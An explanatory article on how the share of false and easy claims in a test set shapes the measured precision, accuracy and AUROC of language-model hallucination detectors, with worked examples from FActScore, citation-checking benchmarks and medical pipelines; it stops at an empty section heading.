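# Easy claims, base rates and the measured accuracy of hallucination detectors

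## What does a hallucination detector do, and which claims are easy?

A hallucination detector is a program that flags false or unsupported statements in a language model's output. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text whether or not it is accurate, and researchers call the wrong or invented parts hallucinations. Developers use detectors to warn readers, hold back doubtful answers, or send them to a person or a search engine for checking.

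Researchers measure a detector's accuracy by running it on statements they have already checked and counting how often it gets them right. The score depends on the test set as well as the detector's skill. A test set can contain many false statements or few, and it can be full of claims so safe or vague that they hardly test the detector. To interpret a figure like "95% accurate", a reader needs to know how many of the statements were false and how many were this easy.

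### False, or only unsupported

The word "hallucination" covers two faults. A statement can be false about the world, or it can depart from a source the model had to follow, such as a report it was summarising. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) uses the common names for these faults, factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination.

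A model's answer can be true but unfaithful to the prompt. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the prompt gives Google's founding year as 2001, but the model answers 1998, which is correct. A detector should flag this answer if it compares answers with the prompt, but not if it compares them with the world. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark (a standard test), draws the lines differently and treats hallucination and factual error as separate problems. The same output can therefore count as an error in one benchmark and as a correct answer in another.

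### The main kinds of detector

The cheapest detectors use numbers that the model produces anyway. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and computes a probability for each. For an answer of L tokens y₁ … y_L to a question x, a common suspicion score is the average

−(1/L) Σ log P(yₗ | y₁ … yₗ₋₁, x),

which rises as the tokens become less probable. The trouble is that wording moves this score too. "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability of a single answer between them, so a model can look unsure of something that it gets right every time.

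A developer can get round this problem by putting the same question to the model several times and checking whether the answers agree. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) draw ten answers and put two of them in the same cluster when each entails the other, so that differences in phrasing don't affect the score. In the simplest variant, the score is −Σ p ln p, where p is each cluster's share of the answers. Ten answers with one meaning score 0, eight with one meaning and two with another score 0.50, and ten with different meanings score 2.30. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C (right) and sometimes KRAS G12D (wrong). The method misses errors that the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception in its training data. *Diversity-Oriented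 Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists the same weakness for consistency checks in general.

Other detectors use the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it writes. A small classifier, called a probe, can learn from labelled examples which patterns in these numbers go with invented content. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to give every token a probability of belonging to a hallucinated name, date or citation. Probes add almost no computation while the model is running, but they need access to its internals and a large amount of labelled text. They may also be less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a similar classifier did worse on kinds of question absent from its training data.

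Unlike these methods, evidence checkers consult a source. They search an encyclopedia, the web or a supplied document, and a model then decides whether the passages they find support the statement. This can catch an error that the model being checked makes consistently, provided the search finds the right passage, but it is slow. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that SAFE, a checker that runs Google searches, took nearly half an hour and cost about 49 cents per response.

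The remaining option is to ask a language model, either the one that wrote the text or another, whether the text contains a hallucination. Such a judge can pick up errors that simpler methods miss, but it also hallucinates, as *HalluScan* (2026) points out. The kinds of detector overlap, and many evidence checkers use a judge as their last step.

### From a biography to a list of claims

A detector also needs a unit to score. One verdict on a whole response works for a trivia answer but is of little use for a page of text. Sentences are also too coarse. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, found that a ChatGPT sentence held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They instead scored short claims with one piece of information each, which they call atomic facts. Obeso and colleagues used even smaller units, scoring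 entities such as names and dates and the tokens inside them, because a detector can score a token as soon as it appears, whereas extracting a claim means waiting for the sentence to end. An entity takes the score of the token rated most likely to be wrong, since the error may be in only part of the entity, such as the final digits of the year in "born in 2002".

Much later work builds on FActScore's procedure of splitting first and then verifying. ChatGPT's biography of Lanny Flaherty, an American actor, illustrates the procedure. It is the first entry in an unofficial copy of the human-labelled data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Flaherty is in the lowest of the five bands of prominence that Min and colleagues used.

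They gave the model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" plus the name, and set aside any reply in which it declined to answer. ChatGPT wrote six sentences about Flaherty. The first describes him as an American actor born on December 18, 1949, in Pensacola, Florida. The rest list films, television series and stage work, and end with praise for his looks and voice.

Next, a language model, InstructGPT, split each sentence into claims, and a human annotator corrected the list. The model found three claims in the opening sentence, and the annotator increased them to five: that Flaherty is American, that he is an actor, his date of birth, the town where he was born, and that Pensacola is in Florida. Over the whole biography, the annotator's corrections raised the number of claims from 28 to 35.

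Another annotator, with experience in fact-checking, then compared each claim with English Wikipedia and gave it one of three labels. "Supported" means that Wikipedia has evidence for the claim. "Not-supported" means that Wikipedia contradicts the claim or has no evidence for it. "Irrelevant" means that the claim is unrelated to the person or depends on another claim already found to be unsupported. Wikipedia does not support Pensacola as the birthplace, so "Pensacola is in Florida" is labeled Irrelevant even though it is true.

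What remains is a division. For a text y,

f(y) = (claims in y that the source supports) / (all claims in y).

Flaherty's biography has 7 supported, 19 not-supported and 9 irrelevant claims, so it scores 7/35, or 20%. A model's FActScore is the average of these scores over the prompts it answers. Trivial claims can inflate the score because every claim has equal weight. For example, the remark that Flaherty is an actor counts the same as his birth date.

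"Not-supported" is a weaker verdict than "false". Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for three. The gap is wider for the automatic version of FActScore, which replaces the human annotators with a search of the person's Wikipedia page and a judge model. When Zhao and colleagues had annotators check 786 claims from biographies using the entire internet, automatic FActScore agreed with them on only 70%.

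### Scoring the detector

Suppose a detector runs over the Flaherty biography. We leave out the nine irrelevant claims, treat the 19 not-supported ones as hallucinated and treat the 7 supported ones as correct. Each remaining claim then falls into one of four cells. "Hallucinated" is the positive class, so a true positive is a hallucination that the detector catches. The cell counts are invented, for a detector that flags 17 claims.

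| | Hallucinated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 true positives (TP) | 2 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 4 false negatives (FN) | 5 true negatives (TN) |

The basic measures all come from these cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of claims that are hallucinated | (TP + FN) / all | 19/26 = 73% |
| Recall | share of hallucinated claims that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 15/19 = 79% |
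| False positive rate | share of correct claims that the detector wrongly flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 2/7 = 29% |
| Detector precision | share of flagged claims that are hallucinated | TP / (TP + FP) | 15/17 = 88% |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | (TP + TN) / all | 20/26 = 77% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and the share of correct claims left unflagged | ½ (recall + 1 − false positive rate) | 75% |

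Accuracy can make a detector look better than it is. A program that flagged every claim would be right on 19 of the 26, or 73%, close to the imaginary detector's 77%. Its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, because it would wrongly flag every correct claim. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, avoid this problem by testing on equal numbers of factual and hallucinated texts, so that guessing scores 50%. They used 14 language models as judges and gave half a point for the answer "uncertain". On encyclopedia and question-answering passages, some with planted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at around 84%, and most of the others scored between 50% and 70%.

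Many detectors give each claim a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, and every measure in the table except the base rate depends on the threshold for flagging. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random hallucinated claim gets a higher suspicion score than a random correct one, with ties counting half. The Flaherty biography has 19 × 7 = 133 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct claim, and a detector that ranks 105 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.79. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

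Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question sets with Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. It averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that doesn't account for meaning. It scored lower on longer text. Kang and colleagues measured 0.813 on trivia questions with GPT-4o-mini but 0.681 on biographies, where none of the dozen detectors they tried scored above 0.717. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues report 0.71 for semantic entropy and 0.90 for their best probes, which had the advantage of being trained on labelled text of that kind.

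Those labels, which Claude 4 Sonnet produced with web search, are sometimes wrong too, so a probe's AUROC measures agreement with imperfect labels. Obeso and colleagues tested the labeller by planting 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It found 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

Detector precision is easy to confuse with factual precision, which FActScore reports. Factual precision is the share of a text's claims that the source supports, so it measures the text rather than the detector. In the example, detector precision is 88%, while factual precision is 27% (7 of 26), or 20% if the irrelevant claims are included.

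A tool can estimate factual precision well and still be mediocre at finding individual errors. Min and colleagues built an automatic evaluator on a small LLaMA model, and it estimated the factual precision of ChatGPT's biographies at 58.7%, close to the 58.3% that human annotators found. An evaluator built on ChatGPT gave a less accurate estimate of 65.1%, but it was better at identifying unsupported claims, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of detector precision and recall) of 80.2 against 70.5. The LLaMA evaluator's estimate was closer because the unsupported claims it accepted were largely offset by the supported claims it rejected.

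### Easy, risky and uncheckable claims

The 35 claims about Flaherty vary widely in how hard they are to judge. An easy claim takes little skill to judge because it is almost always true, generic or a repetition. "He has appeared in numerous films" fits nearly any screen actor. "He has appeared in television shows" repeats an earlier sentence, and "*The Abyss* is a film" would be true in anyone's biography.

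A risky claim is specific and substantive and has a real chance of being false, such as the birth date, the birthplace or the part in *The Sopranos*. An uncheckable claim is one that nobody can judge as true or false, because it is subjective, vague or beyond the available evidence. The clearest example here is "He is a memorable character actor", which the annotators labelled Not-supported, as they did the birthplace. Other tests have different rules for such claims.

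Fourteen of the biography's claims give a particular date, place, screen credit or theatre, and Wikipedia supports only one of them, the part in *Natural Born Killers*. The other six supported claims are all easy: he is American, he is an actor, he has been in films, he has been on television (counted twice), and *Natural Born Killers* is a film. A detector could get those six right by accepting every generic claim, so they don't test whether it can tell a real film credit from an invented one.

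But a claim that looks easy may not be true. In the next biography in the same data, of the actress Marianne McAndrew, the annotators found no support for the claims that she is American and that she is a singer.

Error rates also vary with the subject and with the place in the text. In 2023 Min and colleagues measured the factual precision of biographies written by three models, and found 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. Those models are long out of date, and the variation within each is the more lasting result. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, and PerplexityAI's fell by half even though it could search the web. All three models also made more errors later in a biography than at its start.

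The effect of position persists in a newer model. In biographies by GPT-4o, Zhao and colleagues found factual precision of 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% across everything after the first. To test whether early mistakes cause later ones, they planted errors in the opening sentence and let the model continue. The rest was no less precise, at 91.2%. They conclude that the model uses up its more reliable facts early and then has to use less reliable ones. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) describes a similar concentration of errors at the end of long document summaries. The facts for those summaries are all in the document, so the same explanation does not obviously apply.

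The type of detail matters as well: when Qiu and colleagues broke down hallucinations by entity, numbers and dates had especially high rates.

Later evidence on rarity is more mixed. *PhantomBench* (2026) says it is well established that hallucination concentrates on rarely mentioned concepts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) made models choose between two scientists and found fewer errors when at least one was in the top 1% by fame. With such a scientist in the pair, the error rate fell from 10.9% to 5.1% for the setting labelled GPT-high, and from 38.4% to 27.8% for DeepSeek-low.

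Medical coding is an exception. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and other models on assigning codes from SNOMED CT, a catalogue of clinical terms. How often the models invented a code for a concept was almost uncorrelated (−0.04) with how often the concept appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. Frequency in hospital records may be a poor guide to frequency in training data, which would weaken the result. Even so, test designers probably couldn't identify the risky claims in this field by rarity alone.

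## Why does a detector's precision fall when hallucinations are rare?

The imaginary detector that checked Lanny Flaherty's biography had a precision of 88%, but 73% of the claims it checked were hallucinated. Newer models make far fewer errors. In the GPT-4o biographies that Zhao and colleagues examined, only about 3% of the claims in the opening sentence lacked support. With the same recall and false positive rate, the detector's precision on those sentences would be about 8%, or one correct flag for every twelve false alarms.

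### The formula

Suppose a detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 runs over 10,000 claims. If half of them are hallucinated, it catches 4,000 and wrongly flags 500, so 89% of its flags are right. If only 1% are hallucinated, it catches 80 of the 100 hallucinated claims and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only 80 of its 1,070 flags, or 7%, are right.

To get the general formula, let π be the base rate. The share of all claims that are hallucinated and flagged is π × recall, and the share that are correct but flagged is (1 − π) × false positive rate. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives the formula:

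detector precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, with a flag as the evidence.

| Base rate | Hallucinated claims in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Detector precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 950 | 30% |
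| 1% | 100 | 80 | 990 | 7% |

Better recall hardly helps in the bottom row, where a detector that caught all 100 hallucinations would still have a precision of only 9%. Halving the false positive rate would raise precision to 14%, but the rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of the flags to be right. As a rule of thumb, when hallucinations are rare, most of a detector's flags can be right only if its false positive rate is no higher than the base rate.

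The table assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay fixed while the base rate changes. Medical researchers make the same assumption about diagnostic tests, though they call recall "sensitivity" and one minus the false positive rate "specificity". According to *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide for test developers, the assumption holds if the reference standard is the same and the settings and patients are similar, conditions that may well not be met. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a model in which a rarer disease lowers both the recall and the false positive rate of an unchanged test, with shifts of around 30%. For hallucination detectors, a different mix of claims can also change the false positive rate.

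### Does the formula predict real results?

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked the formula on a detector unrelated to language models. To find when the government or the central bank announced economic news, it scans the price of S&P 500 futures, contracts on an index of large US companies, for sudden two-minute jumps. Huang and colleagues measured its precision on three pools of candidate dates by checking its detections against official release calendars.

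| Pool of dates | Candidates | Base rate | Flagged | Real | Detector precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Fridays (jobs reports) | 200 | 82% | 122 | 111 | 91% |
| Business days 6–16 of each month (inflation reports) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 18% |

The detector's measured precision on the inflation dates was 0.183, and the prediction from Bayes' rule was 0.177. Averaging the detector's results on the first two pools would have given an expected precision of 0.955.

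For the prediction, Huang and colleagues used the recall they had measured in each pool, which nobody could know without the official calendar. Using the average recall from the other two pools instead makes little difference, giving a prediction of about 0.20. They derived the false positive rate, 0.361, from theory. The detector's threshold omits a scaling factor, so ordinary random price movements cross it more than a third of the time.

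A detector this poor still scored 100% on the Federal Reserve dates, because every date in that pool had an announcement and there was nothing to flag wrongly. That pool therefore can't be used to measure the false positive rate. Combining the results doesn't help much either, because the detector's precision over all the dates was 41%, which doesn't describe any of the three pools.

The fixed-rate assumption fails in a study of peer reviews. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) built detectors for statements in a review that the reviewed paper does not support. To train and test the detectors, they planted errors in human-written reviews. Qwen3-32B, an open model they fine-tuned for this task, reached a precision of 0.96 on a test set in which about half of the reviews contained planted errors.

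Two experts then read 1,161 real reviews from NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference, and found 20 hallucinations, a base rate of 1.7%. A version of the detector trained on another conference's reviews flagged all 20, but it also flagged 252 reviews without hallucinations, so its precision was 7%. In a separate check of 200 flags on real reviews, the researchers confirmed 11.

The lower base rate explains only part of this fall. The results on planted errors imply a false positive rate of about 4%. At that rate, precision on the real reviews would have been about 27%, but the actual false positive rate was 22%. The comparison is rough because the two versions had different training data, but it suggests that a test with planted errors can badly understate how often a detector will flag correct text.

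Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training for the task, did much better on the same real reviews. It flagged 20 and was right about 17, a precision of 85%. Its precision was high because it wrongly flagged only 3 of the 1,141 sound reviews, or 0.3%, which is well below the base rate of hallucinations. The 85% is uncertain because there were so few hallucinations, but a detector can evidently be precise even when they are rare.

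### Checking references at a conference

Invented references are well suited to automatic checking because a reference either matches a real publication or doesn't. The organisers of another machine learning conference, ICLR (2026), ran such a checker on submissions and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinated references. They report that it had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it would flag a real paper if the authors had translated its title into English. So at least three people reviewed each paper with flagged references.

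In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) measured how large the problem is for different tools. Their benchmark has 2,526 references in BibTeX, a common bibliography format. Of these, 1,036 are genuine, mostly from five machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the hallucinated references by altering real ones or asking a language model to invent them, and collected 108 from real incidents. The hallucinated references cover 14 types of error, grouped by how much effort a person would need to find them.

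| Effort needed | Types of error |
|---|---|
| One lookup or none | DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) that leads nowhere; invented journal or conference; placeholder authors such as "John Doe"; date in the future |
| Comparing several details | real authors with an invented title; wrong journal or conference; wrong authors; preprint presented as a published paper; real DOI with invented details; details merged from several papers; missing co-authors |
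| Close reading or several sources | title wrong by a word or two; wholly invented but realistic reference; preprint with the wrong venue and year |

Kim and colleagues sorted 72 real cases into these types, and 40 were wholly invented but realistic. The hardest types for language models to detect are wrong authors and slightly wrong titles, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need".

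They tested a simple DOI lookup and twelve language models, which had to judge each reference from memory. False positive rates ranged from 0.043 for the lookup to 0.702 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The next table shows how the precision of some of these tools changes as hallucinations become rarer. Kim and colleagues calculated the figures for hallucination rates of 5% and 2%, and the same formula gives those for the public development set, where 54% of the references are hallucinated.

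| Tool | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 54% | Precision at 5% | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 92% | 33% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 87% | 24% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.161 | 87% | 23% | 10% |
| DOI lookup | 0.218 | 0.043 | 86% | 21% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 71% | 10% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 61% | 6% | 3% |

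All of these models are older than today's best. The 2% base rate is also an estimate, and it may be too high. Kim and colleagues cite an audit by GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, which found fabricated citations in 53 (1.1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. The share of individual references that are fabricated must be much lower, since a paper usually has dozens. But the benchmark also counts a wrong venue or a missing co-author as a hallucination, and these errors may be more common than invented references. At a base rate of 0.5%, Opus 4.7's precision would be 2.9%.

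Letting a model search does not necessarily help. With up to five database lookups per reference, GPT-5.1's recall rose to 0.967, but its false positive rate rose to 0.478, which leaves precision at 4%. Kim and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the model flagging a reference as soon as one database has no match. Real papers are often missing from one of the databases.

They tested this explanation with a simple program that looked up titles in three databases. When it flagged any title missing from at least one database, its false positive rate was 0.729. When it flagged only titles missing from all three, the rate fell to 0.049, but recall also fell from 0.835 to 0.251. At a 2% base rate, by Bayes' rule, the stricter condition raises precision from about 2% to about 9%.

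### Why the ranking barely changes

The order of the tools in the table is the same at every base rate. The reason is easier to see if precision is written as odds, meaning the number of correct flags for each false alarm:

odds that a flag is right = π / (1 − π) × recall / false positive rate.

The base rate affects the odds that a flag is correct only through π / (1 − π), which is the same for every tool, while the ratio of recall to false positive rate varies by tool. That ratio is 9.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 for GPT-5.1, so at any given base rate those odds are nearly five times as high for Gemini. The DOI lookup has a very low false positive rate, but it catches too few hallucinations to have the highest ratio.

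If the rates are fixed, then, the ranking by precision cannot change. In practice the rates vary, sometimes substantially, and tools that are nearly tied can swap places. Opus 4.7's false positive rate was 7.2% when Kim and colleagues ran it in May 2026 and 15.4% when they ran it in September through the same online service. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the order of the models hardly changed. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were too recent to be in its training data.

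The definition of a hallucination can matter more than the base rate. Some people would call citing a real paper with the wrong conference a mistake rather than a hallucination. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on such references as false positives, a different tool ranked first.

The base rate doesn't change how the tools rank, but it determines whether they are practical to use. If a conference has 10,000 references to check and 2% are hallucinated, Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch 95 of the 200 and raise 490 false alarms, which a few volunteers could work through. GPT-5.1 would catch 167 but raise about 4,030 false alarms, leaving people to check 42% of the references by hand.

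### When recall should still decide

GPT-5.1 catches 72 more hallucinations than Gemini in this example, but it also raises about 3,540 more false alarms, or 49 for each additional catch. If missing a hallucination is more than 49 times as bad as having to check a sound reference, GPT-5.1 is the better choice, even though its precision is a quarter of Gemini's.

The number of extra false alarms for each additional hallucination caught depends on the base rate, and at 30% it would be only 2.3. The tools would rank the same by precision, but many more users would sensibly choose the one with higher recall. Kim and colleagues recommend putting recall first when hallucinations are common, when a miss would be very harmful, or when a later stage of review can handle the false alarms. They recommend a low false positive rate for conference organisers, whose reviewers have limited time.

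A model can also do a later stage of review. *MAM-AI* (2026) used a detector called Lynx-70B to check the answers of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The detector missed very little, but only 36% to 57% of its flags were right, because it also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. GPT-5 then re-read every flagged answer and kept only the flags for contradictions and unsupported additions.

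Checking flagged claims a second time raises precision because hallucinations are more common among them than in the original text. In the example with 10,000 claims and 100 hallucinations, 7% of the flagged claims are hallucinated, compared with 1% of all claims. If a second detector had the same recall and false alarm rate, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would keep 64 hallucinations and 99 false alarms. Precision would rise to 39%, while recall would fall from 80% to 64%.

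Kim and colleagues' program, bibtex-updater, settles the references it can match or contradict and passes only the undecided ones to a language model. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, recall was 0.990 and the false positive rate was 0.037. At a 2% base rate, that gives a precision of about 35%, so about two flags in three would be false alarms. They developed the program alongside the benchmark and treat this result as an upper bound on performance.

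### A low miss rate can hide low recall

In the cases so far, either the hallucinated items were known in advance or experts read everything. Outside a benchmark, people usually check only what the detector flags. They learn its precision but not its recall, because the hallucinations it missed are among the claims they didn't check.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about European heart-disease guidelines without consulting the text. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared them with five passages retrieved from the guidelines. The researchers tried four retrieval methods and ran each three times.

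The verifier flagged 606 claims in its first pass, counting repeats across these runs, and the researchers audited every one. Of these, 284 were real hallucinations, 235 were correct claims that the verifier had misjudged, 50 were right according to another source, and 37 followed a different edition of the guideline. Precision was between 44.7% and 50.6%, depending on the retrieval method. Counting the claims from other editions as hallucinations would raise overall precision only from 47% to 53%.

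A second opinion improved precision less than the example with independent mistakes would suggest. When GPT-5.4 re-judged the 606 flags, it agreed with 383, of which 234 were real hallucinations, so precision rose to 61%. The two models often made the same mistakes, with GPT-5.4 repeating 113 of the verifier's 235 misjudgements.

To estimate how many errors the verifier had missed, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five errors. The sample included all 11 claims, out of 300, that GPT-5.4 had disputed. Three of these 11 were wrong, compared with two of the 89 chosen at random. After correcting for the overrepresentation of disputed claims, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong.

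At the estimated miss rate of 3.2%, the 14,274 claims the pipeline accepted would include about 452 errors (95% confidence interval 95 to 963). That estimate is higher than the 284 hallucinations the verifier caught. Recall depends on the number of errors missed, so it can be low despite a small miss rate when the pipeline accepts many claims.

If the 284 and the 452 came from the same set of claims, recall would be 284 / (284 + 452), or about 39%, with a range of 23% to 75% across the confidence interval. On the same assumption, the verifier wrongly flagged only about 2% of correct claims, yet more than half of its flags were false alarms. Masimov and colleagues do not say whether the two counts cover the same claims, so the 39% is an illustration and not a measured recall. The two counts also used somewhat different standards, since the audit looked for contradictions of the guidelines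 and the doctor judged clinical correctness.

The paper also reports its own recall for a single run, 35.6% to 41.2%, which is similar but measures something different. After grouping repeated claims, the researchers had 59 distinct hallucinations that the verifier had flagged in at least one run, and this recall is the share of them that a single run caught. It leaves out errors that no run flagged, so recall over all errors would be lower. Combining three runs raised the figure to between 71% and 80%, with the same omission.

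Lawyers meet this problem when software helps them search millions of documents for evidence. They often estimate recall by sampling only the documents that the software set aside unread. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from the trade body ACEDS, gives an invented example in which this method puts recall at 76%. The estimate falls to 37% when the sample also includes documents that people had read and classified, because the readers had wrongly rejected many relevant ones.

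The cardiology pipeline also left some claims unsampled. Its verifier could label a claim "supported", "refuted" or "unverifiable", and the doctor's sample came only from claims labelled as supported. Any hallucinations among the unverifiable claims would lower recall further.

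## How do easy claims raise a detector's overall score?

The calculations so far have assumed that a detector's recall and false positive rate are the same for all claims, but in practice both vary with the kind of claim. A detector will rarely flag "Flaherty is an actor", but it may well flag a correct birth date, because a wrong date would look much the same. The rates in a paper are averages over all the claims in the test set, so they depend on how many of those claims were easy.

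### A test with 1,000 claims

Suppose a test set has 1,000 checkable claims, 800 easy and 200 risky, and that 1% of the easy claims and 30% of the risky ones are false. A hypothetical detector catches 90% of the false easy claims and 60% of the false risky ones. It wrongly flags 2% of the true easy claims and 25% of the true risky ones. The table gives its average results, so some counts are not whole numbers.

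| | Easy | Risky | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| False claims | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| False claims flagged | 7.2 | 36 | 43.2 |
| True claims | 792 | 140 | 932 |
| True claims flagged | 15.8 | 35 | 50.8 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% | 63.5% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 25% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 70.5% | 92.4% |
| Accuracy of never flagging anything | 99.0% | 70.0% | 93.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.0% | 67.5% | 79.0% |
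| Detector precision | 31% | 51% | 46% |

The detector's accuracy is 92.4%, lower than the 93.2% that a program would score by never flagging anything. On the risky claims alone, the detector is only half a percentage point more accurate than that program.

Balanced accuracy would give that program only 50%. But the detector's balanced accuracy is still much higher overall (79.0%) than on the risky claims (67.5%), because its two halves come largely from different claims. Of the 68 false claims, 60 are risky, so overall recall is close to the recall on risky claims. Of the 932 true claims, 792 are easy, so the overall false positive rate is close to the rate on easy claims:

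(792/932) × 0.02 + (140/932) × 0.25 = 0.055.

The detector wrongly flags a quarter of the true risky claims, and this weakness almost disappears in the average.

Recall, the false positive rate and balanced accuracy do not depend on the base rate as long as the kinds of claim stay the same. Doubling the number of true claims in the test set, with the same proportions of easy and risky ones, would leave all three unchanged. But a test set often has a low base rate because it has many easy claims, which also lower the false positive rate.

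Although easy claims raise the detector's overall score, they lower its precision from 51% on the risky claims to 46% overall, because they add about 7 correct flags and 16 false alarms. Bayes' rule predicts that at a base rate of 1%, even a false positive rate of 2% produces more false alarms than correct flags.

True claims that the detector never flags are a special case because they raise accuracy without changing recall or precision. Suppose the researchers add 1,000 statements as easy as "Florida is in the United States", and the detector flags none of them. Recall stays at 63.5% because it counts only false claims, and detector precision stays at 46% because it counts only flagged ones. Accuracy rises from 92.4% to 96.2%, and balanced accuracy from 79.0% to 80.4%, although the detector is no better than before. The base rate halves, which would normally reduce precision, but the false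 positive rate falls by exactly enough to cancel the effect.

### Splitting AUROC into pairs of groups

AUROC has no threshold, but it has the same weakness. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, repeat the usual view that it is "invariant to different base rates". They also give a formula that shows how it depends on the mix of groups. They were studying scores that rank people, such as defendants or patients, but the formula applies equally to claims:

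AUROC = Σ_g Σ_h P(g | false) × P(h | true) × A(g, h).

Here P(g | false) is the share of false claims in group g, and P(h | true) is the share of true claims in group h. A(g, h) is the probability that a random false claim from group g gets a higher suspicion score than a random true claim from group h. Two groups give four terms, which *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) writes out for clinical models.

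The test set above has 68 × 932 = 63,376 pairs of one false and one true claim. The next table divides them by group and gives each group an assumed value of A.

| False claim | True claim | Pairs | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Risky | 8,400 | 13.3% | 0.70 |
| Risky | Easy | 47,520 | 75.0% | 0.95 |
| Easy | Easy | 6,336 | 10.0% | 0.96 |
| Easy | Risky | 1,120 | 1.8% | 0.85 |
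| All | All | 63,376 | 100% | 0.92 |

The pooled AUROC, calculated over all pairs, is 0.92. Three quarters of the pairs compare a false risky claim with a true easy one, and a detector can rank most of these correctly just by giving specific claims higher scores than generic ones. Only 13% of the pairs test whether it can distinguish a false date from a true one, and its AUROC on those pairs is 0.70.

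A program that gave every risky claim the same high score and every easy claim the same low score, without checking any of them, would do almost as well. It would correctly rank every pair of a false risky claim and a true easy claim, wrongly rank every pair of a true risky claim and a false easy claim, and tie on the rest. Its AUROC would be 0.87. If it flagged every risky claim, its balanced accuracy would also be 87%, higher than the imaginary detector's 79%.

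The following table keeps the detector as it is and changes only the share of easy claims.

| Easy claims | Base rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC | Detector precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 70.5% | 67.5% | 0.70 | 51% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 84.2% | 74.7% | 0.85 | 49% |
| 80% | 6.8% | 92.4% | 79.0% | 0.92 | 46% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 96.5% | 84.4% | 0.95 | 39% |

The same detector has an AUROC of 0.70 in one case and 0.95 in the other, even though its ability to judge each kind of claim is unchanged. A gap that large would normally separate a mediocre detector from an excellent one.

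Differences between groups can also lower the pooled figure, if the detector gives higher suspicion scores to the group with fewer errors. The values of A across groups can differ greatly from those within groups. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on American data about violent reoffending, and its AUROC was 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among white defendants. Across the two groups, it was 0.60 in one direction and 0.81 in the other.

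### Differences between tasks

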